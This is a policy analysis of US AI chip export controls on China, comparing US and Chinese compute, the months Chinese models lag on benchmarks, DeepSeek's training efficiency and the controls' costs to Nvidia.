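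### What counts as one chip

The simplest way to measure the gap is to count AI chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. CSIS adds that the gap in computing power is larger.

Most analysts therefore measure computing power in "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform, then multiplies the result by the quantity of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

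Converting chips to H100-equivalents understates the H20's usefulness and overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though the H20 is strong at inference. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers put the real performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60% of an H100's, compared with nearly 80% on paper.

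The measured gap also depends on the bit length of the operations. Nvidia's B300 does three times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, while Hopper chips such as the H100 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic. A B300 equals 2.3 H100s by 8-bit speed, 3.4 by TPP, which weights operations by bit length, and 6.8 if a 4-bit operation counts as much as an 8-bit one.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecast in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that if no chips were sold or smuggled to China, the United States would add 21 times as much computing power as China in 2026, measured by 8-bit speed. The ratio would be 49 if US developers made full use of 4-bit arithmetic. IFP knew of no frontier developer that was yet training large models that way, so the lower figure was the better guide to training.

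### Counting what is installed

Epoch AI now tracks chips by destination, using customs records and domestic production figures. In October 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* put the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share, including chips China makes itself, at about 10%, a ratio of about seven to one.

An earlier count by Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in large chip clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of about five to one. The difference between this ratio and the later estimate does not prove that China has lost ground, because the earlier count covers only clusters that researchers could identify. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

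Counting chips by location leaves those that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's total, so the Blackwells meant for ByteDance in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Epoch AI's count by owner has the same problem because it assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Under that rule, OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no compute either. The count also excludes smuggled chips.

In early 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated all the computing power Chinese companies can use. The author considers each range 90% likely to contain the true figure.

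| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Chinese companies can use about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted worldwide, or 9% without the chips they rent. If the United States holds 72% of the world total, its lead is about eight to one over the chips inside China and about five to one over all the chips that Chinese companies can use.

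The rental estimate is the least certain. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on the rented chips, because signals take too long to travel to and from China. This objection is weak because the chips mostly exchange data with one another during training, so the distance between them matters rather than their distance from China.

Two checks support the total. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its known models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If he meant 8-bit operations, it equals only half as many. ChinaTalk claims to be right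 only to within a factor of ten.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the current ratio somewhat higher, at between nine and twelve to one.

### Counting what each country adds

China's installed stock includes chips that its companies bought before the controls tightened. The chips each country adds in a year better reflect the effect of current policy, and the US lead is larger by that measure.

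Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 production at 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000, a ratio of 26 to one. This ratio is an imperfect measure of the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells much of its output outside the United States, Huawei has domestic rivals, and Chinese developers also get smuggled chips. It also omits Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

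Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's output below 1% of the combined output of its American competitors, counting only Huawei's 750,000 newest chips.

In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's. Its median case assumed Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, which put the share under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027. An aggressive case with twice as many chips put it at 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

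Huawei has done better than the median case. Epoch AI estimates that it made as many chips in 2025 as the aggressive case assumed, and that its 2026 total will fall halfway between the median and aggressive cases, at just under 4% of Nvidia's computing power. The Council underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but was right that they would provide very little computing power compared with Nvidia's.

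### What chip sales would do to the ratio

In October 2025 the Trump administration was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much new compute the US and China would each get in 2026 under different policies. The table gives the American total divided by the Chinese total.

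| Scenario for 2026 | Chipmakers can expand output | Chipmakers cannot expand output |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No sales, but smugglers take 4% of American chips | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American chip designers sell to China on a large scale | 1.6 | 0.9 |

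The second column is lower because, in that case, every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for everyone else. In the last scenario, China gets slightly more new compute than the United States.

Scott Alexander popularized these scenarios in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He rounded the gap in computing power to 31 times without smuggling, 10 times with smuggling and about twice with large legal sales.

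Smugglers could cut the American advantage by almost two-thirds while taking only 4% of the chips, because China makes so few of its own. IFP expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 26.1 million H100s, measured by TPP, of which the United States would get three-quarters, or 19.6 million, and its partners the rest. That American share is 31 times the roughly 630,000 that IFP expected Chinese companies to produce. Smuggling 4% of American production would bring China about another million, which would more than double its supply and hardly affect the American one.

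The large legal sales assumed in these scenarios did not happen. Trump declined to release the B30A and approved the H200 instead. IFP calculated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the US advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, and the Council on Foreign Relations modelled sales of three million H200s in 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October were about 89,000 chips.

IFP's production forecasts were too low for both countries, but more so for China. IFP averaged two forecasts for Huawei, including one from SemiAnalysis in which output fell sharply in 2026. The average equaled about 420,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's current estimate. Nvidia's output is about 40% above IFP's forecast.

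Using Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Huawei in IFP's calculation, and adding the licensed H200s, gives a US-to-China ratio of about 19 to one without smuggling and nine to one with it. IFP's other assumptions are unchanged, including that Nvidia makes 63% of American output and that Huawei's domestic rivals together make half as much as Huawei. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the ratio without smuggling would fall below 14 to one.

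The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so new chips soon make up most of the total. Suppose the United States starts with eight times China's installed compute and grows at that rate. If it adds 19 times as much as China, its lead rises to about 13 to one within a year. If it adds nine times as much, the lead hardly changes. On these figures, whether the lead grows depends mainly on how many chips smugglers get into China.

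### From a ratio to a lead in time

Computing power matters for the AI race partly because developers use more of it for each new generation of models. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of g every year, a country with 1/R as much compute reaches the leader's present level when its own has grown R times. That happens after t years, where gᵗ = R, or:

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

With fivefold yearly growth, a tenfold gap is a lead of about 17 months, and a twofold gap is a lead of about five months. The table shows the lead at other growth rates.

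| Compute ratio | Growth of 5 times a year | 4.2 times | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 21 |
| 10 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 30 |
| 20 | 22 | 25 | 30 | 39 |

Compute for frontier training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3 times a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5 times a year, also according to Epoch AI.

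Training runs can grow faster than chip production only while frontier developers take a rising share of the chips. Epoch AI says these developers still use a limited part of the world's compute but could take a much larger share within a few years. After that, training growth would have to slow towards the rate of chip production growth, and the same compute ratio would mean a longer lead. Alexander's estimate that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years is consistent with all but the slowest growth rate.

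The formula assumes that both countries' developers have equally good algorithms. If Chinese developers learned to train an equivalent model with half the computing power, a ratio of ten would in effect become five. At fivefold growth, each halving of the ratio shortens the lead by five months, whatever the starting ratio.

It also assumes that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest training run. A government that put twice the American share into a single project would gain another five months. Together with the better algorithms, this would reduce a 17-month lead to seven months. American compute is spread over several competing developers and many other uses, so Beijing could probably gain some time by concentrating its own. But it would have to take chips from companies that need them to serve customers.

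Finally, the formula assumes steady growth. If America's overall advantage rises from 8:1 to 13:1, its lead lengthens by about four months at fivefold annual growth. A sudden release of H200s to China would shorten the lead.

The result applies only to training. A Chinese developer that matched an American model 17 months later might still lack the chips to serve as many users or run as many AI agents at once.

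### How far electricity makes up for weaker chips

China can generate several times as much electricity as the United States, but its chips need more of it to do the same work. IFP reports that the best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix system. This would be a serious handicap for a country short of power, but China has enough electricity to run the less efficient chips.

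Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and supplies its computing equipment with 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

However, electricity cannot make up for the shortage of chips. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has the computing power of nearly 1.2 million H100s. Huawei would need more than its entire 2026 chip output to match it.

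Measuring compute in gigawatts makes China look stronger because Chinese chips use so much electricity for the computing they do. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate China's share of the world total at about 11% in gigawatts. ChinaTalk, which relies heavily on the same data, estimates that China's legal imports and Huawei chips provide about 6% of the world's processing power.

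Electricity could matter more in the 2030s. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of Huawei's system, gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, as American data centres run short of power. The forecast also depends on China mastering extreme ultraviolet lithography by then.

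## Do Chinese AI models show the effect?

In most recent evaluations, the best Chinese models perform about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier. We can't tell from this lag alone whether the export controls worked, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been if their developers could have bought any chip they wanted. Critics cite the short lag as evidence that the controls have failed, since China has stayed this close with several times less computing power.

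### How far behind?

Evaluators measure the lag with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They find when American models last performed no better than the Chinese model does now, and count the months since.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measured China's lag on each day as the time since the top American score was last no higher than China's best score on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

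Applying this method to Epoch AI's newer scores gives a lag of about five months for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6 points, and the first American model clearly above that level, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025.

Another Epoch AI figure often cited in this debate compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters are private, rather than China with the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The two comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at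 least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would lengthen the lag to six months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured longer lags. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics and cyberattacks, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

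CAISI uses a method from school testing that estimates each model's capability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

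Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Zhipu model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. On cyber tasks, it matched a model only four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two Chinese models, but only on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It warns that the results do not show whether open models will match the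 large jump in cyber capability that American models made in April 2026.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, a newer Zhipu model, lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Open models lagged by about seven months on a separate test of visual reasoning, in which models had to interpret photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

| Evaluation | Comparison | Lag |
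|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
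| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

### Why public benchmarks may understate the lag

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in a test of website coding. A week later the British and American government institutes published tests in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, but it had not caught up with the best American models at cyberattacks.

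Such contrasts arise partly because developers can prepare for a public test. The questions may end up in the training data, or a developer may keep adjusting a model until it does well on the benchmarks that customers follow. Private tests prevent most of this. CAISI keeps one called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, they scored 91% and 96%.

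A large difference in ability can also look like a few percentage points on the science questions, because both models answer nearly all of them correctly.

Developers also choose which results to publish. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for it, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). CAISI commits to its list of tests in advance, so it cannot drop those on which American models do badly.

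Some of the most dramatic headlines are based on percentage gaps between US and Chinese models. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by 3% in October, down from about 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7% gap, citing Stanford's AI Index. A 3% gap could represent a month of progress or a year, depending on how fast scores on that test are rising.

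Finally, evaluators can usually test only the models they can access. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or competitive reasons. Chinese models may therefore be further behind the models American companies use internally than behind the ones they sell. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but they have less reason to hold back one that would outperform American models.

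Testing can also make Chinese models look worse than they are. UK AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. But it took care to test V4 Pro fairly, running the model on its own servers and reproducing DeepSeek's published score on the science questions. Its six-month figure for GLM-5.2 is also within the range UK AISI found, though the UK tests covered only one field.

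### DeepSeek V3 and R1

The most famous Chinese models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, are older. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. Both relied on Nvidia's H800 chip (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023.

In its technical report, DeepSeek says that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. Newspapers compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day in late January 2025.

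The $5.576 million covers only V3's final training, including the short stages after pre-training. It excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, according to the technical report. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At $30,000 each, for example, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of the further training for R1 at $294,000. None of these figures is comparable with an American company's total spending, which includes failed experiments, data centres and service to customers.

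V3 still took little computing power to train for its quality. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, though V3 was a much better model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The earlier rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as many.

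DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of slower 16-bit ones. To work around the H800's slow connections to other chips, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the chip's 132 cores to manage communication and scheduled the work so the remaining cores could calculate while data was being transferred.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed two to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods were weaker and their models learned less from the same data.

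Both sides of the debate over controls cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence. Opponents could point out that a small Chinese company had produced what *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. If the controls were meant to keep China far behind, they had failed, and the slow H800 might even have made DeepSeek more inventive.

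Supporters of the controls replied that the H800 was hardly restricted, since it matched the H100 in arithmetic speed. They argued that the case shows what Chinese engineers can do when the US lets them buy good chips, and that Liang's complaint shows the controls had begun to hurt.

The supporters' account of the chips is better. V3 shows that the October 2022 rules were too weak to prevent competitive training, which BIS had in effect already admitted by banning the H800. It does not show that the later rules failed, because Nvidia sold the chips before those rules applied. But the opponents are right that a relatively small cluster was enough. This makes any control harder to enforce, because it is easier to keep millions of chips from a whole economy than two thousand from one capable company.

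### Why is the lag so short?

Chinese companies can use about a fifth as much computing power as the United States has, or about an eighth without the chips they rent abroad. By the earlier calculation, even a fivefold gap should put China at least a year behind. The gap between individual training runs can be larger. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about a sixteenth of the computation used for GPT-5, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi scored 145 on the capability index, and GPT-5 had scored 150 three months earlier.

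The earlier calculation left out improvements in training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A country that is catching up therefore benefits both from its growing supply of computing power and from the falling amount it needs.

If computing power for training grows fivefold a year and the amount needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer's effective computing power grows about 14-fold a year. A fivefold gap then amounts to a lag of seven months, and an eightfold gap to a lag of nine. If computing power grows only 3.3-fold a year, the lags are nine and 11 months. These results are rough, since Ho and colleagues give a range of five to 14 months for the halving time. But they are close to what evaluators have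 measured, so a large gap in computing power may be consistent with a lag of only months.

This explanation works only if Chinese developers get the better methods about as soon as their American competitors. Published papers, open models and the movement of researchers make that plausible, as Arbel and Tokson argue. Methods also pass from Chinese developers to American ones. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. It scored almost the same as R1, which had taken 4.0 × 10²⁴. American developers can evidently train efficient models too, but they usually choose to use much more computing power for their best ones.

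Another possible shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. R1 had already developed good ways of reasoning through trial and error, so the smaller models did not have to repeat that process.

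A developer could also distill a competitor's model by asking it many questions and saving the answers. Chip controls cannot prevent this, because it requires only access to the model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says many people credit distillation for much of China's progress, though several leading Chinese developers deny it. In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and DeepSeek is reportedly having difficulty with such measures.

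Distillation would help explain why Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier without taking the lead, since a model trained on another model's outputs tends to inherit its limits. But learning from published research would produce much the same pattern. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves.

Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to compressing models, adapting them with fewer resources and running them on small devices. DeepSeek says its V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation to keep track of a conversation, according to Inc. Russia. That memory is scarce in China, which gave DeepSeek a strong reason to use less of it. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low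 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's view that American companies generally use their plentiful chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies may give up some performance to save computing power.

The savings are now visible to customers. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* ranked DeepSeek behind American models on cost. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most economical comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, according to CAISI. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, depending on the benchmark.

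But efficiency can make up for only part of a shortage. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and an American developer with ten times as many chips can adopt them. Liang's estimate also suggests that in mid-2024, nearly two years after the controls began, the chip shortage had not made Chinese companies more efficient than American ones.

The remaining explanation is that developers had more good chips than the rules were meant to allow. Some bought H800s while they were legal. Others have rented chips abroad, and several recent models show signs of having been developed with banned Blackwells. Training a competitive model has needed only thousands of chips, so stockpiles, rentals and smuggling could supply the best Chinese developers even if most companies didn't have enough.

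These causes can all operate at once, and the available data cannot separate them, but they have different implications for policy. If developers rely mostly on rented chips, the November rule should set them back. If they rely on shared research, the rule will set them back only to the extent that they lack the chips to use that research.

### Where shortages would show first

A company short of chips will protect its most important training run, because it would lose customers and reputation if its new model were weak. It will cut back elsewhere first, perhaps by limiting how many people can use the model or by running fewer experiments. Benchmarks measure the finished model, so they don't show either of these cuts.

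At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote a lot of computing power to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its supply just to meet demand. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told the same conference that the gap might be widening, despite the excitement over Chinese open models.

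In its technical report on V3.2, its December 2025 model, DeepSeek says the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company used less computing power to train it.

Executives have a reason to complain about chips if they want government help or want to lower expectations. But when a company admits that the shortage has made its own product worse, the statement is harder to dismiss because it may put off customers. Liang, Lin and DeepSeek's researchers also made similar statements at different times, under different rules and with different chips available.

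A shortage of chips for experiments may matter more in the long run than a shortage of chips for serving customers. Developers find better training methods largely by trying many small variations, most of which fail. A company that can run fewer trials has to wait for others to publish what worked, which makes it hard to take the lead. This would be consistent with Epoch AI's index, where American companies made every model that held the top spot from 2023 to December 2025.

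The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad may now be affecting training directly. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed its next releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres elsewhere in Asia cannot fill their capacity.

The same article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, but this is a conjecture. It notes that the best American model now scores 65 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. In June the scores were 60 and 51, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The gap has doubled from nine points to 18, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added ones. The rental rule cannot have widened the gap, because developers had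 already trained these models when it took effect on 19 November.

Measuring the lag in months can make China look closer than comparing its models with the current leader. In the June scores, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, an American model released only 3.4 months earlier, but GPT-5.4 was well below Claude Fable 5, which had just come out. After a sudden American advance, the lag starts small and grows by a day each day until a Chinese model reaches the new level.

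### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, while the best American models remain closed. Some critics say Washington helped cause this. They argue that developers who could not count on American chips or services turned to open models they could run and improve themselves, and that these models then spread around the world.

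Jin and colleagues tested part of this claim by counting forks, the copies programmers make of a software project to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese projects related to language models each gained 0.143 forks a week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference was largest around controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. Zhipu and Moonshot also went from releasing some of their models openly to releasing most of them openly.

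The study reports an association, not a proven cause. The difference is also small, about one extra copy, or fork, per project every eight weeks. Popular new models could produce the same pattern, because they sometimes come out close to policy announcements. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 one week after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. A fork also shows only that a programmer wanted to use open software, not that a company would publish a model that cost millions to train.

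Beijing had favoured open software long before the controls. Jin and colleagues trace the policy to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 and the five-year plan adopted in 2021. Companies also had their own reasons. In his 2024 interview, Liang said open release was more about culture than business and attracted talented engineers. Meta also gave away its Llama models, though it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford.

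The chip shortage could still have made open release more attractive. A closed model runs on chips its owner supplies. Once a model's parameters are public, foreign companies can run it on their own hardware, so a Chinese developer can win users abroad without having the chips to serve them. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, which suggests that commercial position matters as well as national policy.

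Chinese open models have spread. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers use them at similar rates, though American patents hardly ever mention them. Jin's team suspects that companies use the models more than they are willing to disclose in a legal document. Price probably explains much of the appeal. One long run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far in the attack as GLM-5.2, however.

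The export controls probably strengthened a policy China already had. They may have encouraged more companies to publish their models, but low prices and good performance would have attracted foreign users anyway.

### What would have happened without the controls?

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare Chinese AI with how it would have developed without the controls. They cannot observe that alternative, and the usual substitutes for it are poor.

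Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023, three months after the first rules, so it cannot be used to compare the lag before and after October 2022. The lag was shorter in 2025 than in 2024, although the controls had become stricter. This could mean that the controls did not work, or that Chinese developers were improving quickly for other reasons and would have caught up completely with more chips.

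The French company Mistral, which has been able to buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, offers a rough comparison. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored four months earlier. Access to chips is therefore not enough to produce a leading model. China has more engineers and larger technology companies than France, so it might have made much more progress with the same chips, but this comparison cannot show whether it would have caught up with the United States.

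A seven-month lag is therefore compatible with very different effects. Without the controls, China might now be level with the United States, in which case the controls account for the whole lag. China might also be seven months behind anyway, because it still depends on American research. It might even be further behind without the controls, if chip scarcity forced Chinese developers to make improvements they would otherwise have missed.

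The last possibility seems the least likely, because the savings developers made when chips were scarce would have to outweigh the loss of the chips, and those developers say they would rather have had the chips. Some positive effect is more plausible, but the evidence does not support an estimate in months.

The controls have also been too leaky for Chinese models to show what strict ones could achieve. The rental rule of November 2026 will provide a better test, but Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation only a month earlier, so either change could be responsible if the lag grows in 2027. Comparing Chinese companies would help to separate the two effects, since the rule should do most harm to those that rented heavily and much less to those that already owned enough chips.

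## What do the controls cost the United States and its allies?

Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business because of the controls, but sales to other customers have more than replaced it. The company's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, which also makes it hard to argue that its research has suffered. Other harms are more serious. Southeast Asian data-centre companies are losing loans and may lose customers, Chinese retaliation has caused shortages of metals that American factories need, and an American licence order in June 2026 cut off allied users from two leading AI models.

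### Nvidia's lost sales

China once supplied as much as 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia's Blockbuster Sales Growth*. The H20 ban of April 2025 cost Nvidia $2.5 billion of sales in that quarter, when its total revenue was $44.1 billion, and the company expected to lose another $8 billion in the next, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so it could not easily sell the chips elsewhere.

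Losses on the H200 have been much smaller. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). By then Beijing's import limits were the main obstacle to sales.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued the Chinese AI chip market at $50 billion a year. That is $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 11% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* gives for the quarter to October 2026. If China still accounted for 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, it would have bought about $26 billion of chips that quarter instead of $2.4 billion. Both figures probably overstate the loss, because the first assumes that Nvidia would win every Chinese customer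 and the second that Chinese spending would have grown as fast as everyone else's.

The November rule on renting chips abroad could add to the losses, because Nvidia sells chips to the data centres that serve Chinese customers. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, thinks export controls put up to 10% of Nvidia's revenue at risk, according to *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*, an article on a German investor site. At the current rate of sales, 10% would be about $46 billion a year.

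### When every chip has another buyer

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, gave investors a more reassuring account on 1 December. She said some large cloud companies had probably planned to supply computing power to Chinese customers, but most had told Nvidia they had other customers for it. Allowing for the rule, Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth next financial year from 70% to 75%. Even then, customers wanted more than it could supply, according to a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡*.

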